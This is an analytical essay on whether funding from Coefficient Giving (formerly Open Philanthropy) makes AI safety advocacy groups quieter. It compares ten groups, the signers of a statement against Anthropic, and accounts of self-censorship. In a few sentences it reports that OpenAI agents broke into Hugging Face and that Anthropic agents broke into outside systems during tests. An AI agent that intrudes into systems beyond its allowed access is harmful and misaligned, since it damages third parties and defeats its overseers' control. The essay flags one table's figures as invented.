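The split between reallocation and exit depends partly on convention. In the original example, comparing A and C with the later average of 0.23 makes exit about 0.13 and reallocation less than 0.01, but their sum is still 0.14. When C closed, A's share of the field's budget would also have risen from 0.5 to 0.625 even if A's own budget had not grown, because the field's total would have been smaller. Researchers should check budgets in dollars before they say that a funder moved money to A.

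Budget weights can also understate confrontation, because confrontation can be cheap. Alliance magazine describes Extinction Rebellion as probably the best-known climate protest organization and puts its income at around £750,000 in 2019/20. A budget-weighted average would count it far less than a large research institute that few people have heard of. Researchers should therefore also report an average that weights every group equally and a count of outside actions.

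The parts correspond only loosely to the ways that funding might moderate a field. A funder's choices could affect reallocation, entry or exit. If a founder toned down a plan before applying for a grant, the effect would be counted under entry, as a new group that was moderate from the start. Group C may have closed because it refused to soften its tactics in return for a grant. If so, the exit figure would reflect pressure on the group's conduct as well as the funder's choice.

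None of the parts shows what caused the change. C's closure contributes 0.10 whether a funder rejected the group because of its protests, its director mismanaged the money or its founders took other jobs. B may have softened to please a donor or, as the Center for AI Policy's director said of his own group, to please Congress. The total of 0.17 doesn't measure how much the funding moderated the field either, because the average might have changed without it. If public alarm about AI would otherwise have pushed the average up to 0.50, the money could have moderated the field by 0.27.

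### Tax law as a confounder

American law limits how much charities can lobby, so a charity may avoid some outside tactics whoever funds it. A 501(c)(3) charity may not make lobbying a substantial part of its work. Most can instead choose fixed limits, which let them spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 of their charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million. No more than a quarter of this allowance can go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about specific legislation.

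A charity that spends $2 million a year could therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying, of which $62,500, or about 3% of its budget, could be grassroots lobbying. A 501(c)(4) group has no such limit. Private foundations face a heavy tax on their own lobbying and cannot earmark grants for it, but they can give general support to a charity that lobbies.

These rules concern legislation. A charity can hold a peaceful march outside an AI company's office, or publish a harsh report on the company's safety record, without using its lobbying allowance, if it does not also promote a bill. Tax law might explain why charities do little grassroots lobbying, but it does not explain why few protest against companies. Researchers can control for the effect of tax law by comparing groups with the same legal status and recalculating the outside share without grassroots lobbying.

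Funders may also be more cautious than the law requires. One of the common tensions donors face, according to Naimark-Rowse, is doubt about whether tax law allows them to support movements that lobby.

A group's legal status can be a response to funding. According to Rathjen, the tax rules give private foundations reasons to prefer registered 501(c)(3) charities, while some movement groups cannot manage the paperwork and others refuse to register so they can stay independent. If a group became a charity to qualify for grants and then gave up grassroots lobbying, its legal status is a mediator between funding and tactics. Comparing the group only with other charities would hide that effect of funding. Researchers should ask when and why each group chose its status, and report results with and without adjusting for it.

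### Skills, forecasts, age and country

Founders' skills affect both a group's tactics and the grants it receives. Someone with a doctorate in machine learning is likely to start a laboratory and to impress a grantmaker who came from research, while a former union organizer is likely to start a campaign. Researchers can code founders' careers up to when they started the group, and compare groups whose founders had similar experience. They should leave out skills that a founder learned in a fellowship paid for by the same funder, because those may be part of the funding's effect.

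Expectations about when advanced AI will arrive matter for a similar reason. A founder who expects it within two years has little time for a slow research program, and a funder who expects it in thirty may consider that founder reckless. The best control is a forecast the founder published before seeking or receiving a grant. Many founders will not have published one, and asking them now is a weak substitute because their forecasts have changed and they may misremember the old ones. The community's early norms are hard to measure for the same reasons.

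Age is a confounder because an older group has had longer to build a relationship with funders, and may have more staff and government contacts to lose. Researchers can compare groups founded within a year or two of each other, at the same age. This also avoids comparing a group founded in 2014 with one founded after ChatGPT made AI a public issue.

A group's country also affects both its funding and its tactics. Laws on charities and protest differ, and a British group may find it easier to brief ministers than to influence Congress. American foundations must also meet extra requirements when they fund foreign groups without 501(c)(3) recognition, which Rathjen gives as a reason they prefer domestic charities. The simplest control is to compare groups within one country, though there may be very few outside the United States.

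### Small samples and missing groups

A small field has too few groups to control for every confounder at once. Sorting groups into two categories for each of five confounders creates 32 combinations. With 40 groups, many combinations would contain one group or none, leaving nothing to compare within them. A researcher can more realistically choose the two or three most important confounders before looking at the results, then check whether others would change the answer.

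Even a large difference may be due to chance. If three of 12 highly dependent groups ran public campaigns, compared with six of 12 less dependent ones, the rates would be 25% and 50%. But if campaigning were unrelated to dependence, and nine of the 24 groups campaigned anyway, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise about 40% of the time. Changing whether a single group is coded as campaigning would also move its category's rate by about eight percentage points.

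Several years of data help to show the order of events, but ten years of records from 24 groups are not 240 independent cases, because groups keep the same founders from year to year, share staff and react to the same news. Researchers should recalculate the result with each group left out in turn. In the three-group example, leaving out C would remove more than half of the fall, showing that the finding depended largely on one closure.

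A list of registered organizations also leaves out much of the relevant activity. In Koubek's newspaper data, spontaneous or self-organized actors made up 77% of those taking part in protests, so coding only established organizations would have missed most of the protest. An AI safety study should likewise include volunteer groups, short-lived campaigns and people who organize without a legal entity. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors leery of supporting grassroots organizing need to rethink how they evaluate such work* notes that requiring 501(c)(3) registration or an equivalent excludes many movement groups from funding before a program officer considers a proposal.

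Groups that never started are even harder to count. Suppose 40 people each plan a confrontational group and another 40 each plan a cautious one, but 30 of the first 40 give up after hearing what the largest funder likes. The field then has 10 confrontational groups out of 50, or 20%, when it would have had 40 out of 80, or 50%. If the funded groups among those 50 are no more cautious than the unfunded ones, a comparison of existing groups would find no effect of funding, even though the funder's known preferences had cut the confrontational share by 30 percentage points.

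Researchers could look for these missing groups in rejected applications, proposals on public forums, archived websites and the records of programs that help people start organizations. They would also have to ask people about plans they abandoned, which calls for survey methods suited to sensitive questions. The resulting list will be incomplete, and some of the plans on it would have failed with any funder, but leaving them all out would mean assuming that none would have become working groups. If researchers find 30 abandoned plans and think between five and 20 would have become working groups, they can calculate the field's outside share with five groups added and again with 20.

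## Do groups with different funders use different tactics?

Mostly they do. AI safety groups with large grants from Coefficient Giving mostly do research or place people in government. The groups that protest or call for a halt to AI development mostly get their money elsewhere. The main exception is the Center for AI Safety, which took millions of dollars from Coefficient Giving under its former name, Open Philanthropy, and led a public attack on Anthropic in November 2026.

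### Ten groups compared

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, has a dominant funder and uses quiet tactics. It runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group to investigate. Epoch AI also has a dominant funder and uses quiet tactics. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $26 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026, including $22.7 million in general support that October.

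| Group | Known support and size | Main tactics | Strongest public demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redwood Research | $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving | Technical research, an investigation for OpenAI | None prominent |
| Epoch AI | About $26 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026; 22 staff in 2025 | Research on trends in AI | None prominent |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Open Philanthropy effectively created it; more than a dozen AI fellows in 2023 | Placing fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks | None, according to its director |
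| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022 | Research, talks with policymakers, public statements | Rejection of Anthropic's "attempt to amass power" |
| SaferAI | Jaan Tallinn is its primary funder | Rating AI companies | Better risk management by named companies |
| Encode AI | Supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Policy advocacy, helping to organize an open letter | A slower automation of AI development |
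| Future of Life Institute | Large gifts from Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin | Open letters, public campaigns, grading companies, grants | A pause in training the most powerful systems |
| PauseAI | Future of Life Institute is its largest funder; over 100 volunteers | Protests, flyering, lobbying workshops | A halt to "dangerous frontier AI" |
| PauseAI US | Future of Life Institute and individual donors; three staff in late 2024 | Protests, lobbying Congress | An international treaty to pause frontier AI |
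| Stop AI | No known foundation grant; five co-leaders in 2026 | Protests at AI companies, civil disobedience | An end to the development of advanced AI |

Redwood, Epoch AI and Horizon owe much of their growth to Coefficient Giving, and none of them campaigns. The four groups that have called for a pause or a halt get their money mainly from other sources. SaferAI and Encode fall in between, having criticized companies or helped to call for a slowdown. Their known backers are Tallinn and his fund.

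Several details fit the pattern less well. The Future of Life Institute accepted money from Open Philanthropy in 2015 and 2016 and still called for a pause in 2023. PauseAI US spends part of its time in private meetings with congressional staff, which is an inside tactic. The Center for AI Safety attacked Anthropic four years after receiving its large grant, so the grant does not show how much the center depended on the funder by then.

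The four groups that want a halt are also closely related. The Future of Life Institute funds two of the others, and the founders of Stop AI came out of PauseAI, so the four provide less evidence than four independent groups would. The three quiet groups are a tiny sample of Coefficient Giving's grantees. Protesting can also make a group well known, so a list of familiar names probably exaggerates the contrast in tactics.

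### PauseAI and its donors

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the open letter that inspired its name. It held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). Early on, PauseAI counted more than 15 protests in seven countries and over 100 other events, such as flyering sessions and lobbying workshops. It later reported more than 2,000 members on the chat platform Discord and over €40,000 in small grants to volunteers' projects. Google, a leading AI developer, also gave it $10,000 a month in free advertising.

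PauseAI had raised about €715,000 over two and a half years by late 2025, or less than €300,000 a year on average. Redwood's $36 million grant was more than 40 times that total. The Future of Life Institute was PauseAI's largest donor, and Goldman reported that it still was in April 2026.

PauseAI US is a separate organization, led by Holly Elmore. In a November 2024 appeal, PauseAI US (2024) put its costs at about $300,000 a year, mostly salaries. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had earlier given it some smaller grants, but gave it nothing in its main round. PauseAI US needed $150,000 to last until mid-2025, and one donor gave $90,000, or 60% of that. The donor wanted a global moratorium on advanced AI and was disappointed that the big funders still concentrated on technical safety work.

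The group's finances have since improved. The Future of Life Institute's grant record, *PauseAI US* (2026), lists a grant of $200,000, about two thirds of a year's spending at the 2024 rate. The institute was openly paying for outside tactics, since the grant's stated purpose was to raise public awareness of the issue and involve communities, with the message that nobody should build powerful AI before people know how to make it safe.

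PauseAI US relied heavily on a few donors but did not become quiet, because those donors wanted public campaigns. Heavy dependence on funding should predict moderation only when the main funder prefers it. A study that recorded how dependent each group was, but not on whom, could miss the effect.

PauseAI US adapts its message to its audience. Felix De Simone, its organizing director, spoke to 16 congressional offices in about three months and planned to meet more than 50 others in the next six. He recommended describing a pause as "pro-safe innovation" and comparing AI with aviation and nuclear power, which governments already regulate. Like the Center for AI Policy, the group softened its language for Congress, but it kept asking for an international treaty to pause AI.

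PauseAI US also argued that its strong demands help more moderate groups by making those groups' requests seem reasonable. Haines concluded that donors responded this way during the civil rights movement. If AI safety donors do the same, protests could bring more money to research institutes and lobbyists.

### The split over breaking the law

PauseAI has also restrained its own activists. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were involved in PauseAI before they founded Stop AI in 2024. They wanted to use illegal civil disobedience, which PauseAI rejects. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Stop AI then protested against OpenAI, and Reichstadter went on a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Police later arrested him at OpenAI, and a judge barred him from its premises.

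PauseAI had no Open Philanthropy grant, so fear of losing one cannot explain the split. It may have worried about other donors, or hoped for a first grant from Open Philanthropy, but it had plenty of other reasons to keep its distance from people who wanted to break the law. Elmore describes her aim as democratic change by democratic means. PauseAI also vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging to avoid being linked with extreme views.

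An attack in April 2026 showed how easily a protest group can become linked to violence. Police accused a 20-year-old man of trying to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The man had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI said that he had never been a member and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence. But Elmore had to answer reporters' questions about him while preparing a peaceful demonstration at the Capitol.

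Stop AI also limits its tactics. Its current leaders say they are committed to nonviolence in both actions and statements. The group says it removed both founders in 2025, the same year as an internal dispute reportedly over whether to abandon nonviolence.

Activists can thus restrain one another without pressure from the field's largest funder. Some of the restraint among Coefficient Giving's grantees would presumably exist without its grants. PauseAI's history cannot show how much, because refusing to break the law is a much weaker restriction than refusing to protest.

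### Channeling or sorting

The ten groups would differ in the same way whether funding had changed their tactics or founders with different tactics had ended up with different funders. For example, eight founders might all plan public campaigns. If four of them then won large grants and dropped their campaigns to keep the funder happy, there would be four quiet, well-funded groups and four campaigning groups without a large grant.

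In a second example, four of the eight founders only ever wanted to do research, and they apply for the grants and win them. The other four plan campaigns and either don't apply or are refused. The result is again four quiet, well-funded groups and four campaigning groups without a large grant. But if the funder had never existed, there would have been eight campaigns in the first example and only four in the second.

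Sorting can still be a selection effect, but how responsible the funder is depends on why the campaigners didn't get its money. The funder is responsible if it rejected them because of their tactics. If they stayed away because they object to its ties to AI companies, it may never have had the chance to decide whether to fund them.

Redwood and Epoch AI seem more likely to have found funders who already favored their tactics than to have changed tactics for funding. Research is central to both groups' work, and neither is known to have given up a campaign to get a grant. These two cases are weak evidence about founders who abandoned a campaign before their group had a name or a website.

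A better way to compare groups with different funders would be to give them the same opportunity to act and record which of them take it. The November 2026 statement against Anthropic comes close to such a comparison.

### Who signed the statement against Anthropic

*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signers declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI even as it warns that such AI could escape human control. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of promoting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

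Signing counts as an outside tactic under the coding rule above because the statement criticizes a named company. The statement would score low for the strength of its demands because it contains no demand for a law or a halt. It is a useful test because all signers endorsed the same words, and both Moskovitz and Tallinn had invested in the company it criticized.

Soon after its release, *The MisAnthropic Statement* listed about 90 names, including these people from AI safety groups:

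| Group | Signers on the early list |
| --- | --- |
| Center for AI Safety | Dan Hendrycks, executive director |
| Future of Life Institute | Max Tegmark, chair; Anthony Aguirre, president; Jason Van Beek, chief government affairs officer |
| PauseAI | Maxime Fournes, chief executive; Joep Meindertsma, founder |
| PauseAI US | Holly Elmore, executive director |
| ControlAI, a campaign group | Andrea Miotti, chief executive; Connor Leahy, US director |
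| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Nate Soares, president |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, at Berkeley | Mark Nitzberg, executive director |
| CeSIA | Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, executive director |
| The Midas Project, a watchdog | Tyler Johnston, executive director |

Nobody on the early list gave an affiliation with Redwood, Epoch AI, Horizon, SaferAI, Encode, Stop AI, GovAI or METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. So only four of the ten groups compared earlier had leaders on it. If the Center for AI Safety counts as a Coefficient Giving group, one of the four Coefficient Giving groups and three of the six others had leaders on the list.

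The channeling hypothesis predicts a difference in this direction, but the evidence is thin. The three signers among the six others are the Future of Life Institute and two groups that it funds. Their signatures may reflect closeness to the institute as much as distance from Coefficient Giving. Stop AI did not sign either, probably not because it was afraid to criticize Anthropic, since its co-founder went on hunger strike outside the company's headquarters. Perhaps nobody asked its leaders to sign, or they did not want to appear beside signers who want AI built as fast as possible.

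Past grants did not keep people off the list either. The Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Berkeley center have all received money from Open Philanthropy. But if groups stay quiet to protect their next grant, their current dependence on a funder matters more than their past income. A researcher would need each group's accounts for 2026, and would have to check whether a group became bolder after its funding ended or lost the funding because it had become bolder.

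The early list is also a poor sample of everyone who signed. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety described itself as joining a coalition, but it led the effort, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Its staff may therefore have influenced whom to invite before the release, and most early signers were professors, authors and heads of organizations. About 430 people had signed by the evening of November 19 (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and more than 1,000 had signed five days later (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Junior staff at Redwood or METR could be among them.

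With the full list, a researcher could match signers to each group's staff as of November 18 and calculate the share who signed. It would be fairest to compare people who do similar work, such as machine learning researchers at groups with different funders. The numbers might still be small. If three of 60 researchers at highly dependent groups signed, and six of 60 at other groups, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time.

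People may also have declined for reasons unrelated to grants. METR needs access to Anthropic's models and information for its evaluations, and its staff may think an evaluator should not join a campaign against a company it evaluates. Others may disagree with the statement. Someone who considers every leading AI company unsafe could still object to singling out Anthropic.

A second list of signatures would help to distinguish a general reluctance to sign public statements from a particular reluctance to criticize Anthropic. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) calls for keeping humans in charge of AI and is not aimed at Anthropic. Its backers include ControlAI, PauseAI, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. A group that signed neither list probably avoids public declarations in general. If a group signed in March but its staff did not sign in November,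 reluctance to criticize Anthropic becomes a more plausible explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the Future of Life Institute lists the declaration as one of its projects, and groups close to the institute were more likely to sign.

### Criticism of Anthropic and OpenAI

Researchers could learn more by comparing how the same groups respond to Anthropic and to OpenAI, because a statement about one company cannot show how a group treats that company's rivals. If money from Anthropic's shareholders makes a group protective of the company, the group should criticize Anthropic less often than OpenAI for similar conduct, and this difference should be larger than among groups without such funding.

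Bass (2026), a critic who wants Congress to investigate Anthropic, claims that Good Ventures holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. He argues that METR depends on Good Ventures' money, so it cannot judge Anthropic independently. To support that, he would need to show what share of METR's income comes from Good Ventures and that METR treats Anthropic gently.

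METR's public record gives his claim only limited support. In October 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm, but called its risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A group protecting Anthropic's share price would probably have avoided that phrase, especially a month before the shares began trading. But one review cannot show whether METR would have been harsher with OpenAI.

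To find out, a researcher could list incidents at both companies over several years and record whether each group publicly criticized the company within a month. These results are invented:

| | Criticized OpenAI | Criticized Anthropic | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups funded by an Anthropic shareholder | 60% of incidents | 40% of incidents | 20 points |
| Other groups | 70% of incidents | 62% of incidents | 8 points |

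The figures for Anthropic alone differ by 22 points, partly because the shareholder-funded groups are quieter in general and criticize OpenAI less often too. Comparing how each group treats the two companies removes this effect. The other groups' gap of 8 points estimates how much more leniently groups would treat Anthropic than OpenAI without the shareholder's money, perhaps because Anthropic behaves better. Subtracting it from the shareholder-funded groups' gap of 20 points leaves an extra gap of 12 points.

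Differences in the severity of the incidents could produce those 12 points without any favoritism. Suppose three quarters of OpenAI's incidents are severe, but only a quarter of Anthropic's are. Suppose also that, whichever company is responsible, the shareholder-funded groups criticize 70% of severe incidents and 30% of minor ones, while the other groups criticize 74% and 58%. These rates would reproduce every figure in the table. The extra gap would appear only because the shareholder-funded groups ignore minor incidents more often than the other groups do, and more of Anthropic's incidents are minor.

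The remedy is to compare incidents of similar severity. People who don't know which company was responsible should rate the severity before anyone looks at how the groups reacted. In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests, which makes these incidents a natural pair to compare, though not an exact one. METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, while Anthropic disclosed four separate incidents.

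General safety grades are a poor substitute for rating each incident. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first on risk assessment and gives failing grades only to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. It also describes how Anthropic and OpenAI moved from banning military uses of their models to seeking defense partnerships, another possible pair. But because the institute campaigns against AI companies and funds other groups that do the same, its grades are not a neutral standard for judging those groups' criticism.

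A dispute in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as an incident. Someone leaked a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic's head of federal affairs defended the draft as an attempt to turn the company's published proposals into legal language. Nathan Calvin, known for his work as Encode's general counsel, then published nine criticisms of Anthropic, including its $500 billion in computing deals, its weaker safety commitments, and the draft bill's limits on state laws.

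Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that four of the nine items were ordinary business, defended two as necessary flexibility and agreed that the company could have handled the other three better, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He also listed costly steps that Anthropic had taken for safety, such as strong safeguards against biological weapons. The same post could count as criticism of nine incidents if a researcher accepts Calvin's view, or of three if the researcher accepts Amodei's. Researchers should therefore settle the list of incidents before reading what the groups wrote about them.

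A group's absence from the MisAnthropic Statement is weak evidence that it has been silent about Anthropic. Encode is not on the early list, but Calvin, a lawyer closely associated with it, had publicly attacked Anthropic a month earlier. Encode's supporters include Tallinn's fund, so money from an Anthropic investor did not prevent the criticism.

Incidents also have to become public before anyone can criticize them. A company that publishes more about its models' failures gives its critics more material, and private lobbying usually becomes public only if somebody leaks it. Researchers could reduce this problem by separating incidents that a company disclosed from those that outsiders uncovered.

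Personal ties are harder to control for. Staff at groups close to Coefficient Giving may have friends or former colleagues at Anthropic, and people are often reluctant to criticize friends in public. Some of these ties long predate the grants. Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, for example, were debating AI strategy together in 2013, before Anthropic existed. Such ties are a possible confounder, so researchers should compare groups that had similar ties before their first grant.

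Deciding which groups count as shareholder-funded is also difficult. Tallinn holds Anthropic stock, but according to a commenter on the appeal by PauseAI US, he generally does not vote on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. The fund's recipients might belong with the other groups if his influence comes through the choice of grants, but they belong with the shareholder-funded groups if it comes through their gratitude for his money. A researcher should calculate the gap both ways.

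Groups that receive no money from shareholders may still hope for some. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. Stan reports that, before the listing, Coefficient Giving's chief executive expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. If that prospect makes every group gentler toward Anthropic, the comparison will understate the effect of shareholders' money, because the baseline groups will have softened their criticism too.

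## What grantees and rejected applicants say about self-censorship

Several people in AI safety say that Open Philanthropy's money made others afraid to be bold in public. None of them identifies a specific statement or protest that a group gave up to please the funder. The strongest evidence of pressure is Open Philanthropy's own acknowledgment that grantees worry about criticizing it and sometimes change their plans after a casual remark.

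Self-censorship is hard to observe because a group that does it well never gets into a dispute with its funder. Its staff also have a reason to keep quiet about it while they want another grant. Those who speak up tend to be people whom the funder rejected or who no longer want its money, and they have the least reason to censor themselves.

### What the funder acknowledges

*Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly* describes some of the advice Open Philanthropy gives its program officers. According to the document, potential grantees often fear that criticizing the funder could lose them funding. Staff hear little criticism by default, so they ask grantees what they would say if they were complaining by the water cooler. They also periodically send out a survey that allows or requires anonymity.

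According to the same guidance, if a program officer says offhand that some activity would be good, a grantee will occasionally submit a major proposal to do it, even if the grantee has good reasons to think it a bad idea. Officers are supposed to say when a thought is off the cuff and that they would defer to the grantee's judgment.

The funder had no reason to invent this problem, so its admission deserves a lot of weight. But the guidance is general and doesn't mention AI or protest. The effect could also make groups either more or less moderate, depending on the program officer's preferences. An officer who praised a public campaign, for example, might receive a proposal for one.

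Open Philanthropy also tells its officers that they often need to hide how interested they are in an idea, so that people don't plan around a grant that may never come. This protects applicants from wasted work, but it may also leave them to guess the funder's preferences from rumors and from which other groups got money.

### Four critics and what they know

People outside Open Philanthropy make stronger claims. One of them is Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong. The table compares his main claim with three others.

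| Speaker | Claim | Basis | About tactics? | Speaker's stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holly Elmore, PauseAI US | Open Philanthropy refused to consider pause advocacy in 2023 to help Anthropic | First-hand for the refusal, inference for the motive | Yes | She was trying to raise $1 million |
| Oliver Habryka, Lightcone Infrastructure | Public criticism of Good Ventures can cost a group its grant | His "honest best guess" | Yes, but about criticism of the funder | His group could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money |
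| A LessWrong commenter on AI policy | Open Philanthropy tried to block people from explaining AI risks to policymakers | Says they saw it, but names nobody | Yes, mostly inside tactics | Unknown |
| A LessWrong commenter on the funder's politics | Open Philanthropy made opaque decisions and deliberately gave MIRI only part of a grant | Mixed, including rumor | Only the rumor | Unknown |

### Elmore's account of 2023

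In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elmore wrote that Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause as a policy or an advocacy goal. She says she now knows that the real reason was that Open Philanthropy serves Anthropic's interests, and that its staff lied to her.

Elmore took part in those conversations, so she is a good witness to the refusal, but she inferred the motive. She does not describe anyone at Open Philanthropy mentioning Anthropic. She also does not repeat the reasons staff gave her, so it is hard for others to judge whether those reasons were nonsensical.

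Open Philanthropy had close personal ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, who became Anthropic's president. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he explained that he was leaving Open Philanthropy's staff because he no longer did much grantmaking and did not want people to be confused about that, especially given his marriage. He also wanted to get away from the "particular power dynamics" of philanthropy. He kept his seat on the board.

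These ties could have given the funder a motive, but they don't show that anyone acted on it. Open Philanthropy also had other possible reasons to turn down pause advocacy. It wrote in 2020 that it often could not tell whether a policy goal would help or harm. A commenter on Elmore's post suggested that people disagree about how the public would receive a pause movement, how much safety work is possible inside AI companies and how likely a disaster is.

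The post was also a fundraising appeal. Elmore projected a budget of $440,000 and hoped to raise $1 million for 2026. An account of a corrupt funder might attract donors who distrust Open Philanthropy, but could also put off those who respect it. Elmore had already left effective altruism and was not trying to win its approval.

Her story is mostly about rejection, since she went on to organize protests anyway, but one part resembles self-censorship. She wrote that the forum's moderators had reprimanded her for being upset with its members, and that she had mostly stopped posting there because she felt she couldn't make her case if it made people feel bad. The pressure came from moderators, but researchers who asked people only whether they had held back would count her and might wrongly attribute her silence to funding.

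### What Habryka said in 2024 and 2025

In 2024 Habryka replied to Muehlhauser's post about his team's grants. He agreed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with people who criticized it, but guessed this was much less true of Good Ventures. He thought public criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz could strongly affect whether a grant went through, and that criticism of Open Philanthropy would also hurt the chances of a grant a little. Muehlhauser answered several of Habryka's other points but not this one.

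Habryka had gone further in an earlier comment on LessWrong, though he said he was speculating and was more likely than usual to be wrong. He wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted grantees who would not say anything weird or controversial, but that it would never tell them so. Groups that failed to take the hint, he thought, would get less and less money.

This theory is hard to disprove, because if a funder never states a rule, the absence of a stated rule can't count against the theory. But Habryka was more specific about AI companies. He thought grantees could safely criticize OpenAI, because Open Philanthropy's relations with the company had already collapsed, but that criticizing Anthropic was "slightly risky". In his view, grantees could mix praise with criticism, but could not tell Anthropic that it was harming the world or should stop. He also thought Open Philanthropy had been worse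 about this in the past.

If he was right, the comparison of incidents at the two companies proposed earlier should show the widest gap for the harshest criticism.

He also doubted that Redwood Research could have obtained Open Philanthropy's money at the time, although he called himself quite uncertain. Redwood is now funded by a $36 million grant from the same funder. He may have been wrong, or the funder may have changed since 2024.

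In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a 2025 podcast episode with Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, Habryka said he thought the pressure arose because Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation and Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. In his view, a project therefore had to be *obviously* low in reputational risk, and a safe project that took an hour to explain would lose out. Telleen-Lawton (2025), in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, called the episode "pretty one sided". Open Philanthropy had declined to record its own episode, and the hosts read out its written reply at the end.

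A commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly rejected the "PR" explanation as too narrow. The commenter quoted him saying that energy, attention, stress and political influence were more limited than money, and that he could not separate himself from responsibility for what his grantees did. Another participant thought Moskovitz had confirmed the broad outline and objected only to details.

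Self-censorship depends less on Moskovitz's exact motives than on what applicants believe about them. He wrote that he would not explain particular decisions, because critics used any extra information to attack him, and that he would "choose to be less legible instead." A group that cannot find out why the funder refused others has to guess, and even a small suspicion can silence it. Suppose a group thinks there is a 10% chance that a blunt statement would cost it a $2 million grant. The expected loss is $200,000. Few statements seem worth that much, so the group will stay quiet even if the funder would not have minded.

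Habryka had a reason to blame the funder's concern with reputation, because the alternative explanation for losing its support was that his group's work was not good enough. But he had no grant left to protect, so he could speak more freely than a grantee.

### Two LessWrong commenters

The accusation most directly about conduct comes from the commenter on AI policy, who wrote in the same 2024 discussion that they had seen Open Philanthropy try to "block or restrain" several efforts to explain AI risks plainly to policymakers. They also said that people close to the funder habitually checked with others before doing anything and were more willing to criticize action than inaction.

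The commenter thought Open Philanthropy would reply that the messengers were too inexperienced and the risks too high, and conceded that some of this gatekeeping might have prevented harm. They also thought the blocking had become less severe. But they named no group, date or message, so nobody can check the story or ask the people involved about it.

They offered one example that others can check, but it gives their claim little support. They suspected that the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction would never have happened if its director, Dan Hendrycks, had been deeply involved in Open Philanthropy's circle. But the center had a large grant from Open Philanthropy by then. An Open Philanthropy employee also said in 2023 that colleagues were excited about the statement and had spent time finding more signatories before publication. The statement was mild, so this help doesn't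 show that Open Philanthropy would have helped with a harsher one.

The second commenter, who compared conformity to complimenting a dictator's clothes, was writing in the debate over whether Open Philanthropy had controlled beliefs about AI timelines. They alleged that Open Philanthropy had made demands about who could teach or hold power at the Atlas Fellowship, had funded MIRI at a third of the full amount for "signaling reasons", and often hid the reasons for its decisions even from grantees. The commenter said they had been left to predict grants using their "sense of 'fashion'".

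That last remark is a first-hand account of trying to guess a funder's preferences. The claim about MIRI is the easiest to check, because the commenter says Open Philanthropy stated its reason. Even if the claim is accurate, it concerns how much a funder gave and does not show that MIRI softened anything in response. The commenter's only claim about tactics is a rumor they find credible, that Open Philanthropy would not fund AI advocacy because it wanted to stay on good terms with AI companies.

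### Accusations that people withdrew

Some of the stories have turned out to be wrong. One writer claimed that Open Philanthropy could not support AI Safety Camp, a program that trains newcomers to the field, because one of its leaders had taken controversial public positions and funding it would be "political suicide". The head of the Open Philanthropy team that had evaluated the program replied that the leadership's involvement in Stop AI's protests had played no part in the refusal. The writer promised to correct the text.

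The reply comes from someone who knew how the team made the decision but also had an interest in protecting the funder's reputation. They carefully limited their general claim to programs that train AI safety talent, where they thought it "quite unlikely" that involvement in protests would, on its own, be a significant factor. This leaves open how the funder treats applicants whose main work is protest, and whether protest counts against an applicant when the funder has other doubts.

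In a separate thread, someone who had accused Open Philanthropy of breaking a promise to a grantee apologized after hearing from a person involved. The accuser had misunderstood the order of events. They still worried about AI safety having a single dominant donor, but wrote that Open Philanthropy was not at fault in this case.

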